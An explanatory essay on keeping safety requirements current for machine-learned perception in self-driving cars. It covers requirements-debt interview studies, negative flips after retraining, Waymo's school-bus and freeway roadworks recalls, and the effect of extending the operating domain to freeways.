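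Roadworks change the world on a smaller scale and far more often. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists six occasions in April 2026 when Waymo cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix. On 18 May, seven more entered freeway lanes under construction in the San Francisco Bay Area by driving between the cones. Waymo says the software failed to recognise the zones, gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. Better detection alone might therefore not have been enough, and the July recall changed both the recognition and the priorities. *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways* (Sinkewicz, 2026) reports two more recalls in November, one concerning closed lanes and the other concerning places where people direct traffic by hand.

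### Requirements debt

Such changes accumulate as requirements debt, which consists of requirements that a team has left incomplete, inconsistent or outdated and that someone must repair later. For the main study of this debt in perception systems, published in April 2026, Saeeda and Abraham interviewed 13 practitioners and three researchers for about an hour each between March and June 2025. They coded over 800 passages from the transcripts and sorted them into 18 sub-themes, from sensor technology to cybersecurity.

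The form of debt most specific to learned components is semantic drift, where the documented requirement no longer matches what the model has learned to do. SMIRK's requirement on false positives could drift in this way because it depends on the training data.

A validation backlog builds up when models change faster than testers can check them. If a team retrains every two weeks and a full validation takes six, it can fully validate only one model in three. It has to release the others on partial evidence or hold them back.

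Perception systems often combine camera, radar and lidar data in a fusion model, which engineers have to recalibrate whenever a sensor's specification changes. If they put this off, calibration debt builds up. The sensor data no longer match the model's calibration, and the whole system becomes less reliable.

Safety assurance lag means that the hazard analysis and safety case describe an earlier system or rest on an earlier way of assessing risk. One software engineer told Saeeda and Abraham that as tools and methods change, "the risk analysis will give different scores". A hazard the team once rated acceptable may therefore need attention even if the car has not changed.

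The paper lists more than fifteen kinds of debt, many of which overlap. Validation debt and verification debt, for instance, both refer to checks that a team has postponed. The four above seem the most useful because each needs a different repair. Engineers fix semantic drift by rewriting the requirement or changing the model, a backlog by running the tests, calibration debt by recalibrating, and assurance lag by redoing the hazard analysis.

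Two of the interviewees also describe different ways of judging a new model. A machine-learning engineer accepts a regression if a more important improvement elsewhere justifies it. A solution architect calculates the accuracy in every scenario and judges the model by the lowest. Suppose a retrained detector gets better at finding cars by day but slightly worse at finding pedestrians at night, which was already its weakest condition. The new model is worse by the architect's rule but may be better by the engineer's. If the specification doesn't state which rule applies, the same written threshold can mean different things for successive releases.

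Saeeda and Abraham argue that requirements debt comes less from negligence than from data and models changing faster than requirements work can keep up. They call the debt a by-product of innovation "rather than a management failure". This is plausible, and the backlog in the example above can arise even when engineers are careful. But managers choose how often to release. A company that can't review its requirements every two weeks could retrain less often or assign more people to the reviews. Saeeda and Abraham also suggest, as a topic for later research, that time pressure, poor documentation and weak coordination may lead to requirements debt, and managers have some control over all three.

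### What engineers reported earlier

Khan Mohammad Habibullah and colleagues held seven group interviews with 19 people at five companies between December 2021 and April 2022 for *Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems*. One participant described how volatile learned models are. Teams set requirements on sensors, calibration, data and labels, but a slight deviation in any of these may cause "complete degradation of the entire system" instead of a slight loss of quality. This undermines the usual way of writing a tolerance, which assumes that a small deviation has a small effect.

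The same interviews show how a team can work with only high-level metrics. One participant's team combines these metrics with a database of driving scenarios, runs millions of the scenarios, and analyses the results statistically. In *Requirements and Software Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems*, a longer version of the study, Habibullah, Heyn and colleagues report that practitioners generally track such metrics over catalogues of scenarios instead of specifying exact behaviour.

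High-level metrics are useful when models change often because they don't refer to a model's internals, so they still apply after retraining. But an overall safety score can stay level while detection of pedestrians at night gets worse. The score also depends on the scenarios in the catalogue, and if nobody adds electric scooters or new kinds of roadworks, the catalogue becomes outdated instead of the requirements.

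Another participant expected requirements on the function to stay the same for 100 years while the technical requirements below them change. The York example fits this fairly well, since staying in the lane is a more lasting goal than an accuracy of 0.889. Participants often had difficulty connecting the two levels. Seventeen of the 19 talked about breaking requirements down into smaller ones, and one described how a function requirement passes through several "translations" before it becomes a requirement on data, with things easily getting lost on the way.

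Some teams don't try to write all the requirements first. One participant thought it impossible to capture the behaviour of an autonomous vehicle in requirements, and described starting with a rough set and discovering the rest through tests on real roads. When a team works this way, the document falls behind the system because requirements are added only after testing reveals them. This isn't necessarily bad practice, but for a time the car does something that no requirement describes, and someone has to make sure the requirements catch up before the release.

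Data maintenance received less attention. Heyn, Habibullah and colleagues (2023), in *Automotive Perception Software Development*, used the same interviews and then asked people at an industry workshop to vote on which data topics mattered most. Data selection came first, and none of the 46 votes went to data maintainability. The vote was small and informal, but the result is worrying if the data partly determines what the component does. A separate set of ten interviews by Heyn (2023), in *An investigation of challenges encountered when specifying training data and runtime monitors*, covered training data and the checks that run while the car drives. *RE for AI in Practice* (2025) later covered the rules on labelling.

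Participants in 2021 and 2022 talked mostly about how hard it was to write requirements at all, while those in 2025 talked more about keeping them current. The difference may come from the questions, since Saeeda and Abraham's interview guide included questions specifically about evolving requirements.

### How much weight the interviews can bear

Two researchers coded Saeeda and Abraham's transcripts independently and reached an agreement, $\kappa$, of 0.8. The usual form of this statistic corrects for agreement by chance:

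$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of passages on which the coders agreed, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would have agreed by chance. If they would have agreed on 10% of passages by chance, a $\kappa$ of 0.8 means they agreed on 82%. This is a good result, but it only measures how consistently the researchers labelled what people said. Two coders can agree that an engineer is describing outdated requirements when the requirements are up to date.

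None of these studies compared a requirement document with the model it was supposed to describe. Saeeda and Abraham also didn't measure debt, so a manufacturer can't use their paper to estimate how many of its requirements are likely to be outdated, how quickly they become outdated, or what it costs to repair them.

The published quotations also support the categories less directly than one might expect. For semantic drift, the paper quotes a researcher who says that a good perception system must track objects in three dimensions and predict where they will be. That is a reason requirements might change, but the researcher doesn't mention a document that failed to keep up. For delays in repeating old checks, the paper quotes a remark that computing will move "from binaries into quantum in the future", which is speculation about hardware that no car uses for perception. The other coded passages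 may contain better evidence, but in the published ones the authors often infer a particular kind of debt from a remark about changing technology.

The sample is narrow too. Saeeda and Abraham describe the participants as coming from 13 international companies, but their list names 11, most of them Swedish or with a base in Sweden, such as Volvo, Polestar, Scania and Zenseact. One, Wabtec, mainly makes railway equipment. Heyn and colleagues defend choosing Sweden for the earlier study by arguing that its car makers are large international groups or belong to them. That argument is fair for car makers but weaker for robotaxi companies, which own their fleets and can update every car within days. Only one of Saeeda and Abraham's interviewees, from Cruise, worked for such a company.

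The two sets of interviews are also not fully independent. Researchers at Chalmers and the University of Gothenburg led both, and Zenseact and Kognic employed co-authors of the earlier papers and interviewees in the later study. Agreement between the two shows that the problem has persisted among a group of connected companies, but it is weaker evidence than a replication elsewhere would be.

Interviews are still a good way to find out why requirements become outdated, because the people who skip an update usually know why they skipped it. But interviews can't show how common the problem is. To measure that, a researcher would have to take the specifications for two successive releases, test both models against each statement, and count the statements that no longer hold or that nobody can test anymore. The study would be tedious and would need a manufacturer willing to share its files.

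### Registers and release pipelines

Saeeda and Abraham recommend that companies keep debt registers, which list outstanding revalidations and compliance gaps. They also want teams to do requirements work inside the release pipeline, the largely automated sequence that builds, tests and deploys each version, and to update safety cases with each cycle of retraining. They did not test any of these recommendations. *Applying a Requirements-Focused Agile Management Approach for Machine Learning-Enabled Systems* (2026) reports that the wider field also still lacks validated techniques for requirements on qualities such as safety, and that empirical evidence is scarce.

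*Business-Driven Technical Debt Prioritization* (2020) followed an ordinary software team for six months as it kept a register of its technical debt, meaning shortcuts of all kinds in the software. It counts 209 items in total, 10 of which the team had repaired before the study began. During the six months the team repaired 62 items and found 69 new ones, so the number outstanding rose from 130 to 137. The register evidently helped the team see its debt and choose what to repair, but it didn't reduce the total. Even a complete list of a perception system's outdated requirements would leave cars running on them until someone updated them.

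A register also needs someone to notice the debt. *An initial Theory to Understand and Manage Requirements Engineering Debt in Practice* (2022) includes survey questions that treat detecting, measuring, tracking and repairing requirements debt as separate activities, and a register mainly helps with tracking. Measurement looks especially hard. A literature review, *Identification and Measurement of Technical Debt Requirements in Software Development* (2021), includes the idea of comparing the user needs a team has identified with all possible needs, but nobody can count the needs a team has neglected when the vehicle drives on open roads.

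Requirements work inside the pipeline has a longer record in telecoms. *T-Reqs* (Knauss, Liebel and colleagues, 2018) describes a tool that keeps requirements as text files in git, the system many programmers use to record changes to code. A team can propose changes to requirements much as it proposes changes to software. *Aspects of Modelling Requirements in Very-Large Agile Systems Engineering* (2022) reports that an Ericsson department, where more than 30 teams develop one product, has used the tool since 2017. Five years of use is decent evidence that engineers will tolerate the method, but it doesn't show whether the requirements were correct. Git also can't detect when a requirement should have changed but didn't.

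*ReqToCode* (2026) adds such a warning for ordinary code. The tool links each requirement to the code and tests that implement it, and keeps checking that the links are intact. The paper illustrates this with a simplified vehicle component whose requirements include rejecting stale sensor readings. These links would not be enough for a learned component, because retraining changes the numbers inside the model but may leave the code unchanged. Every link could then stay intact while the behaviour drifts. The links would also have to include the model version, its data and its test results, and a change to any of these would have to prompt a review of the requirement.

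Bennaceur and colleagues come closest to testing a remedy on a perception system. Their method, REAL, generates driving scenarios from a grammar of permitted conditions, so that the failures it finds occur in conditions the system is meant to handle. Engineers then work out what kept the system from meeting the requirement and decide whether to change the data, the model, the rest of the system or the requirement itself. The researchers evaluated how far such changes help the system meet its requirements, but only on their simulated braking system, so it remains unclear whether a manufacturer's engineers would keep following this process through a year of frequent releases.

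## What can go wrong when a model is retrained?

A retrained model can be better on average and still break a safety requirement. In an invented example, a manufacturer tests the old and new versions of a pedestrian detector on the same 100,000 camera frames. The old version gets 2,000 frames wrong and the new one 1,500, so the error rate falls from 2% to 1.5%.

But the improvement of 500 frames is a net figure. The new model corrects 1,200 of the old model's errors and makes 700 new ones. Suppose 60 of the new errors fall in one slice (a subset of the data that shares stated conditions) of 1,000 frames showing pedestrians at night in rain. The old model got 30 of these frames wrong, and the new model still gets those 30 wrong.

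| | Frames | Old model's errors | Corrected | Newly wrong | New model's errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Night in rain | 1,000 | 30 | 0 | 60 | 90 | 3% → 9% |
| Everything else | 99,000 | 1,970 | 1,200 | 640 | 1,410 | 2.0% → 1.4% |
| Total | 100,000 | 2,000 | 1,200 | 700 | 1,500 | 2% → 1.5% |

If the specification allows an error rate of 5% at night in rain, the old model met that limit but the new one doesn't. The failure is hard to see in the total error rate, because the 60 extra errors add only 0.06 percentage points to it.

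### Negative flips

A negative flip is a case that the old model got right and the new model gets wrong. Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, define the negative flip rate (NFR) as the share of all test cases that flip in this way:

$$\text{NFR} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left(a_i = y_i \text{ and } b_i \neq y_i\right)$$

$N$ is the number of cases, $y_i$ is the correct answer for case $i$, $a_i$ is the old model's answer, and $b_i$ is the new model's. The term $\mathbf{1}(\cdot)$ is 1 when both conditions hold and 0 otherwise. In the example, the NFR is 0.7% overall and 6% at night in rain.

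The change in the error rate equals the rate of new errors (the negative flip rate, or NFR) minus the rate of old errors that the new model corrects (positive flips). Here that is 0.7% − 1.2% = −0.5%. A team that sees only the −0.5% can't tell whether the new model made 700 new errors or none.

Slices with more errors can also have more flips, so Yan and colleagues use a relative NFR to compare them. They divide the NFR by the value expected if the two models' errors were independent, which is $(1 - \text{ER}_{\text{old}}) \times \text{ER}_{\text{new}}$, where ER is the error rate. In the example, the relative NFR is 0.48 overall and 0.69 at night in rain, so the slice stands out even after allowing for its higher error rate.

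The formula is meant for classifiers, which give one answer per image. For a detector, someone has to decide what counts as a case. If a case is a whole frame, as in the example, a frame in which the old model missed a distant pedestrian already counts as wrong, so the new model can miss a child near the bumper in the same frame without causing a flip. Counting each pedestrian separately avoids this.

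Like York's limits, the NFR does not measure how errors cluster in time. At 30 frames per second, the 60 new errors could be 60 pedestrians missed for one frame each, or one pedestrian missed for two seconds.

Retraining a model changes which inputs it gets wrong, even when everything else stays the same. Yan and colleagues compared two ResNet-152 image classifiers that differed only in their random starting values. Both were 78.3% accurate on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, but they differed on 10.4% of the images. The negative flip rate (NFR) is the share of all images that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. If each model alone is right on half of the images where they differ, replacing one with the other gives an NFR of 5.2% and no gain in accuracy. Even replacing AlexNet, an early network, with the much more accurate ResNet-152 gave an NFR of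 3%.

If the last model met a requirement on one slice, that is fairly weak evidence that the next one will, even if nobody has changed the training data for that slice.

### Training the new model to keep the old one's successes

Between 2020 and 2024, researchers proposed several ways to reduce negative flips and tested the methods on image or text classifiers. A team can avoid all negative flips by releasing the old model again, so the aim is to reduce them while keeping the new model's improvements.

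Yan and colleagues call this positive-congruent training. Their main method, focal distillation, adds a second term to the usual training objective:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}} + \lambda \sum_{i} \left[\alpha + \beta \cdot \mathbf{1}\left(a_i = y_i\right)\right] D_i$$

$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}$ is the ordinary penalty for wrong answers, and $D_i$ is the distance between the two models' outputs on training example $i$. The weight $\alpha$ pulls the new model towards the old one on every example, and $\beta$ strengthens that pull on the examples the old model got right. In the version with the fewest flips, $D_i$ is half the squared distance between the models' raw scores.

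Researchers have also tried ensembles, in which several separately trained models process each image and the system averages their outputs. Averaging cancels out much of the random difference between training runs, but both the old and the new version have to be ensembles.

The table gives their ImageNet results for retraining the same design on the same data. The positive flips are calculated from the other figures and the old error rate, which was 30.24% for the single model and 26.07% for the ensemble.

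| Method | New error rate | Negative flips | Positive flips | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary retraining | 30.29% | 6.44% | 6.39% | 12 million |
| Focal distillation | 30.47% | 2.35% | 2.12% | 12 million |
| Ensembles | 25.98% | 1.70% | 1.79% | 187 million |

Focal distillation removed nearly two thirds of the negative flips while raising the error rate by 0.18 percentage points. But it also removed about two thirds of the positive flips. On iNaturalist, a collection of photographs of plants and animals, negative flips fell from 7.77% to 2.71% and positive flips fell further, from 7.40% to 1.62%. The method is supposed to copy the old model mainly where that model was right, but here it seems to have made the new model resemble the old one almost everywhere.

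That did little harm in this experiment, because the new model had no new data to learn from and its gains were largely due to luck. A manufacturer usually retrains to fix particular errors, so it would need to check that the method doesn't preserve those errors too.

A simpler approach, giving more weight in training to examples the old model got right, was unreliable. It reduced the NFR slightly on ImageNet but raised it from 7.77% to 11.07% on iNaturalist.

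Ensembles had the fewest flips and the lowest error rate, but they had nearly 16 times as many parameters to store and run. Yan and colleagues consider this impractical at large scale and treat ensembles as a target for methods that need less computation. In a car, the extra computation would also make it harder to produce an answer quickly.

Weight interpolation avoids that cost. Schumann, Mansimov and colleagues (2023), in *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation*, start from the old model, train it further on the old and new data together, and then mix the two sets of weights:

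$$\theta = \alpha\,\theta_{\text{old}} + (1 - \alpha)\,\theta_{\text{new}}$$

Setting $\alpha = 0$ gives the new model, and $\alpha = 1$ gives the old one. The paper reports up to three times fewer negative flips while keeping the accuracy gain, and the final model is no slower to run. In all but one experiment, some value of $\alpha$ above zero reduced flips without losing accuracy. Averaging the weights of several new models before mixing in the old one reduced flips about as well as an ensemble of new models. This takes more training but leaves only one model to run.

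Their experiments used text, such as requests to a virtual assistant, and no more than 1,500 training examples, which is very different from training a detector on road images. The method also requires the old and new models to have the same structure, so it wouldn't help when a manufacturer changes the network's structure. Still, it looks like the easiest of these methods to try on a car, since engineers can test ten or so values of $\alpha$ without retraining. They could choose a value that meets the limit in every important slice, instead of the one with the best average.

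*Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (Angioni, Demetrio and colleagues, 2024) describes a kind of regression that the ordinary negative flip rate (NFR) misses. The old and new models may both classify an image correctly, yet the new one be easier to fool with a small, deliberate alteration. A robustness negative flip occurs when no alteration within a set limit fools the old model but at least one fools the new model. Angioni and colleagues found such flips even when the new image classifier was more robust overall.

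Their training objective has three weighted parts. The model has to classify altered images correctly, stay close to an existing improved model, and stay close to the old model wherever the old model withstood the alteration. They report that this limits both kinds of flip better than the methods they compared it with. The main drawback is the extra computation during training, which includes a search for the most damaging alteration of each image.

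Engineers can count flips in the same way for frost and fog, which worry most drivers more than deliberate attacks do. With the human thresholds from Hu and colleagues, an image would count as a flip if the old model gets it right at every level of frost people can tolerate and the new model gets it wrong at one or more of those levels. Testing only on clear images would not reveal these flips.

All these methods reduce the total number of flips, but none gives extra weight to the flips that matter most for safety. If focal distillation worked as well on the invented detector as it did on ImageNet, it would cut the 700 negative flips to about 255. Those 255 could still include all 60 from the rainy-night slice, leaving that slice's error rate at 9%. One possible extension is to raise $\beta$ for training examples from slices linked to a hazard, though someone would have to test whether this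 just moves the flips elsewhere.

### Should a release be allowed to get anything worse?

The machine-learning engineer in Saeeda and Abraham's interviews accepts a regression when a more important gain justifies it and might release the new detector, but the solution architect judges a model by its worst scenario and would not release it.

A rule against any negative flip would be a bad rule. It would block a retrained model that fixes 1,200 known errors but introduces 700 new ones. Hardly any retrained model could meet it, because two runs of the same training differ so much. Testers also couldn't confirm that a model met it. If they find no flips in 1,000 independent frames, they can say with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 0.3%. The rule would also forbid harmless flips, such as missing a pedestrian behind a fence 150 m away.

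The engineer's rule has a different problem, because it can move risk from one group of people to another. A retrained model might find more cars by day but miss more people crossing the road at night in rain. Someone has to decide in advance which of these trade-offs are acceptable. A team that decides after seeing the results may be tempted to find a reason to release the model it has spent months training.

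Phil Koopman, a robotaxi critic who has worked on autonomous vehicle safety for about 30 years, proposes a standard that doesn't depend on the previous release. In *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, he writes that a robotaxi should behave in any specific situation "at least as safely as a careful and competent human driver" would. Under this standard, a detector may get worse in a slice where it exceeded the requirement, as long as it still meets it. That seems better than zero regression, though it depends on how finely one divides the situations. With 1,000 slices and a 5% chance of a false alarm in each, about 50 would appear to fail even if nothing had got worse.

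Zero regression makes sense for a short list of cases, such as reconstructions of past crashes, where a repeat would be hard to defend. For slices linked to a hazard, a fixed limit is safer than a comparison with the last release. If each release may be one percentage point worse than the one before, the error rate at night in rain can rise from 3% to 9% over six releases that all pass. Elsewhere, the engineer's rule is probably fine.

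### A new prediction method and an old rule

Negative flips show how one model has changed, but they may not show what the rest of the car will do with the new model's output. Waymo's school bus recall is the clearest public example. Waymo changed the prediction component, so the cars could still have driven off even if a perception system had correctly found every bus, red light and stop arm.

After the release of 20 August 2025, the software sometimes concluded that a car waiting for a school bus was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle. The rule to stay stopped for the bus's signals then conflicted with the rule to avoid blocking priority vehicles. According to NHTSA's recall report 25E084, the rule about blocking had been in the software before that release without causing this behaviour.

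Waymo says that its updated software no longer prioritises moving out of the way over staying stopped for a school bus. This suggests that a requirement was missing, which could be as short as "remain stopped while a school bus shows its stop signals, even if the car appears to be in the way". Under that requirement, a car that has recognised the signals stays stopped even if the software wrongly predicts what the bus will do, so the next change to the predictor should not bring the fault back.

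Tests of the predictor alone might not have caught this, because a new predictor can be more accurate overall and still make the few errors that trigger the rule. The flip formula is more useful here if each case is an encounter between the whole car and a school bus, in simulation or on a test track. The right answer is that the car stays stopped. An encounter in which the old release waits and the new one drives on is then a negative flip, whichever component caused it. (Choosing which encounters to rerun after each change is a problem of its own.)

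Ordinary test driving would probably have missed it as well. Waymo linked 12 traffic citations to the behaviour, from 25 September to 14 November. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) gives the company's mileage as about two million miles a week, which means roughly one citation per 1.2 million miles. The behaviour must have been more common than that, since not every incident leads to a citation. But at the citation rate, a 100,000-mile test would have had a more than 90% chance of finding nothing.

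### From the first event to the recall

The August release reached most of the fleet in mid-September. Waymo dates the first known event to 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then drove on while the stop arm was out. The company found this event through its own monitoring. On the same day in Atlanta, a Waymo car stopped at a side street, then drove around the front of a school bus and along its left side while students were getting off. A media report of the Atlanta incident led NHTSA to open an investigation on 17 October.

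During October, Waymo's engineers investigated a rise in such events and found the cause. On 30 October, the company's Field Safety Committee decided to release a hotfix outside the normal schedule. Waymo installed it in stages on all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November. The process took eight weeks from the first known event. More than five of those weeks passed before the committee's decision, so faster software delivery alone would not have helped much.

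The school district in Austin, Texas, documented 19 incidents and asked Waymo to stop driving when children were being picked up or dropped off. The district had put cameras on all 519 of its buses in 2024 (School Transportation News), which may be why so much of the evidence comes from Austin. In *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, an email of 24 November, Topka (2025), who heads NHTSA's defects office, asked Waymo whether it would comply with the district's request, whether it had a fix, and whether it planned a recall. According to the district, Waymo refused to halt operations around schools, and there was a new incident on 1 December (Claims Journal, 2025).

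Waymo's Safety Board decided on the recall the next day, after considering how often human drivers illegally pass school buses. The company filed it on 10 December and said the behaviour had caused no collisions. The cars had the fix by then, so the recall did not change how they drove.

### Why the incidents continued

On 12 January 2026, almost two months after the fix, another Waymo car passed a school bus in Austin. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, describes the incident in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The empty car was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. It then sent a remote assistant in Michigan the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove on with the bus's stop arms still out. Five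 vehicles with human drivers also passed the bus, and nobody crashed.

The NTSB's account is preliminary, and the agency has not yet determined the probable cause, but the sequence it describes differs from the one in the recall report. The car stopped, requested remote assistance and acted on a wrong answer. Nothing in the account suggests that the software had judged the car to be blocking the bus. If the software treated the bus's signals as inactive once the assistant had said they were, a better order of priority between the two driving rules would not have prevented this. Preventing it would require a rule for remote assistance, for example that one person's answer cannot override signals the car has detected itself.

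Koopman had already doubted that the recall's explanation was complete. He points out that in many of the videos the cars don't visibly stop or even slow down, whereas the recall describes cars that stopped or were stopping and then moved off again. The January incident suggests that one kind of illegal pass had several causes, but it doesn't confirm his reading, since that car did stop. Koopman also speculates that a switch to end-to-end learning caused the problem, but there is no public evidence for this.

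Koopman's comparison with human drivers is less convincing. He divides 24 violations by a fleet of about 200 Waymo cars in Austin to get 12 per 100 cars, and estimates about 1 per 100 human drivers. But a robotaxi is on the road for much more of the day than a private car, so it meets more school buses. Violations per stopped bus would be a fairer measure. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA asked Waymo how many times each car had encountered a stopped school bus, which exact software version was running in each incident, and what related design changes it had made since March 2020. With those answers, an investigator could calculate the violation rate for each software release.

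Waymo's own comparison has the same weakness as the average in the invented example. In response to one of the Austin incidents, the company said its cars had 12 times fewer crashes that injure pedestrians than human drivers. That may well be true, but the figure covers all driving, not just encounters with stopped school buses.

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, RQ26006, into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA identified happened after Waymo said the fix was complete. The agency will assess whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents. A query can lead to a new or wider recall, but it is not a finding that the fix failed.

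Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements around school buses and had "received no citations since March" (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix*, 2026). The lack of citations is encouraging, but schools close for the summer, and a car can pass a bus illegally without getting a ticket.

Even if most of the incidents came after the fix, it could still have worked fairly well. About nine weeks passed between the wide deployment of the August release and the end of the hotfix, and about 50 between the hotfix and the query. If NHTSA had counted 20 incidents in the first period and 21 in the second, most would have come after the fix, even though the weekly rate had fallen by about 80%. The real totals are confidential, according to Bot Mutiny, so outsiders can tell only that the fix did not end the incidents.

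Koopman argues that Waymo should have treated stopped school buses as outside its operational design domain until it could handle them. Waymo took roughly that approach in two later recalls while it worked on remedies. It tightened its weather limits to keep cars away from flooded roads, and it restricted freeway driving because of construction zones.

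## What must be rewritten when a vehicle is allowed into new conditions?

Koopman advised shrinking the ODD until the cars can handle school buses. Companies more often enlarge it by adding a city, a season or a type of road, and can do so without changing the software. In Zave and Jackson's notation, $D, S \models R$, the machine still meets its specification $S$, but some of the domain assumptions in $D$ are false where the car now drives. Engineers then have to find every requirement that relied on those assumptions. The effect of speed is the easiest to calculate.

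### The same pedestrian at 65 mph

Suppose a manufacturer has approved a car for city streets at up to 30 mph and now wants to allow it onto freeways at 65 mph. The perception system must report a person in the lane while the car can still stop. The stopping distance is

$$d = vt + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

where $v$ is the speed, $t$ is the delay before the brakes act, and $a$ is the deceleration. Take $t$ = 0.5 s and $a$ = 6 m/s², which is firm braking on a dry road. At 30 mph (13.4 m/s), the car covers 6.7 m during the delay and 15 m while braking, or about 22 m in all. At 65 mph (29.1 m/s), it covers 14.5 m and then 70.4 m, or about 85 m. The speed has slightly more than doubled, but the distance is almost four times as long because braking distance grows with the square of speed.

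A person's height in a camera image is inversely proportional to their distance from the camera, so a pedestrian at 85 m looks about a quarter as tall as at 22 m and covers about a fifteenth of the area. The table is for a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels and adds a wet road, where $a$ is 3 m/s².

| | 30 mph | 65 mph |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping distance, dry road | 22 m | 85 m |
| Stopping distance, wet road | 37 m | 155 m |
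| Distance covered in four seconds | 54 m | 116 m |
| Height in the image of a 1.7 m person at the dry stopping distance | 78 pixels | 20 pixels |

A detector that reliably finds pedestrians 78 pixels tall may be poor at finding them at 20 pixels, so the city test results are weak evidence of how it will perform on the freeway. If the detector reports a pedestrian only at 22 m, which was enough in the city, the car will still be traveling at about 62 mph when it reaches them. A lens with four times the focal length would restore the 78 pixels, but its field of view would be only about a quarter as wide. The manufacturer would probably have to add a camera instead of replacing one, or rely more on radar and lidar.

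The delay may also grow beyond half a second. Detectors tend to miss a very small figure in some frames, so the tracker may need longer to confirm that someone is there. Another half second would add 14.5 m of travel at freeway speed.

How much of an old requirement can be kept depends partly on whether it is written in seconds or meters. SMIRK's rule starts at four seconds to collision, so its range grows with speed. On a dry road, that still leaves enough room to stop at 65 mph, but on the wet road in the table it is enough only up to about 47 mph. Hawkins's stop-sign requirement uses a fixed range of 80 m. Freeways don't have stop signs, but a team might copy the 80 m into a requirement for signs that close a lane. A car that first reacted at 80 m would still be going about 17 mph when it reached the sign.

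### Assumptions that came from city streets

Under ISO 26262, engineers rate each hazardous event by how badly it could hurt people (severity), how often the car is in the relevant situation (exposure), and how easily the people involved could avoid the harm (controllability). Allowing the car onto freeways can change all three ratings. Severity goes up because the car has 4.7 times as much kinetic energy at 65 mph as at 30 mph. Exposure to pedestrians probably goes down because few people walk on freeways.

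Suppose a car meets a person in its path a hundredth as often on a freeway, but a collision is ten times as likely to kill. The detector could then miss people ten times as often per encounter for the same number of deaths per mile. But the people on a freeway are mostly in a few kinds of place, such as roadworks and the area around a broken-down car, where a limit based on average exposure would be far too weak. Roadworks need their own limit, so York's method would give them their own partial operational domain (POD).

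Roadworks can also invalidate a requirement's assumptions about road geometry. York's lateral-error limit of 0.66 m assumes a lane 3.7 m wide. If a road crew narrows the lane to 3.0 m, a centred car has only 0.60 m to spare on each side, so it can meet the requirement and still put a wheel over the line.

Perception requirements for new conditions must cover how objects are arranged as well as any new objects. A detector trained in cities has probably seen thousands of cones and police cars, but on a freeway their arrangement matters more. A row of cones may close a lane, and several police cars driving slowly side by side may be running a traffic break, in which officers hold back everyone behind them. Even if the detector found every cone, the planner could still steer between two of them. The requirement must therefore be that the system recognises when a lane is closed, using cones as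 one of the clues.

Many requirements written for city driving also use stopping as the fallback. A car that stops on a quiet street because its software can't interpret the scene is mostly a nuisance, but on a freeway it is an obstacle in the path of traffic moving at 65 mph. Engineers therefore need to revisit each requirement that ends in "otherwise, stop".

### Writing down an ODD and extending it

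ISO 34503 (2023), the international standard for describing an ODD, arranges its attributes under three headings:

- scenery, which includes road types, lanes, junctions and temporary structures such as roadworks
- environmental conditions, which include weather, lighting, connectivity and particles in the air such as fog, dust and smoke
- dynamic elements, which include other traffic and the vehicle's own speed

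For each attribute, engineers state what the system may drive in, for example roads with limits up to 30 mph and rain up to a certain intensity. The taxonomy works well as a checklist. It covers roadworks, smoke and flooded roads, all of which led to recalls in 2026. But listing a condition doesn't enable the car to recognise it.

Engineers also have to decide how the ODD treats conditions that nobody listed. If it permits everything it doesn't exclude, a police traffic break may fall inside it only because nobody thought of one. An ODD that excludes everything it doesn't permit seems safer, but the car then needs some way to detect that a traffic break has taken it outside the ODD.

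A small expansion can create a lot of work. A city ODD with three kinds of weather, by day and by night, has six combinations. Adding freeways, with and without roadworks, creates 12 more. For each new combination, someone has to decide whether each limit on the model carries over, needs a new value or doesn't apply.

Developers usually expand in stages, which makes problems easier to trace. If a car drives well on dry freeways by day but badly after its developers add night driving, they would check lighting first. Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, describes Waymo's expansion as a multi-step process that includes closed-course trials and phased testing on public roads. Roadworks are hard to leave for a later stage, though, because a crew can close a lane on any freeway on any night. Almost any freeway ODD therefore includes roadworks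 from the first day, even if the document doesn't list them.

Waymo has published general methods for judging whether a release is ready, but neither its recall filings nor the press reports about them give the criteria that the freeway service had to meet. A useful criterion would specify how many closures the cars must pass, of which kinds and in what light, and how many errors Waymo would accept. It would also have to cover tests with a specialist at the wheel. If the specialist brakes before the cones, engineers still have to work out, usually in simulation, whether the car would have stopped by itself.

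### Waymo's year on the freeway

Waymo expanded its driverless service to freeways around San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix in late 2025. The Associated Press's *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) lists these as the first areas, and by November 2026 the service also covered freeways in Miami and Austin.

Waymo cars drove past ramp closure signs in Phoenix once on 11 April 2026 and five times on 19 April. According to the company's filing with NHTSA for recall 26E035, its Field Safety Committee began reviewing these events the next day. The committee restricted freeway driving until the company had taken operational measures, which included improving the cars' awareness of closures and their response to them.

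Whatever those restrictions covered, they did not keep cars off Bay Area freeways on 18 May, when seven drove between cones into closed lanes. This was a different kind of error from the one in Phoenix, where a list of planned ramp closures might have kept the cars out. The Bay Area cars entered from the next lane, so to stay out they needed to recognize the closure from the cones beside them or have an accurate record of which lanes were closed.

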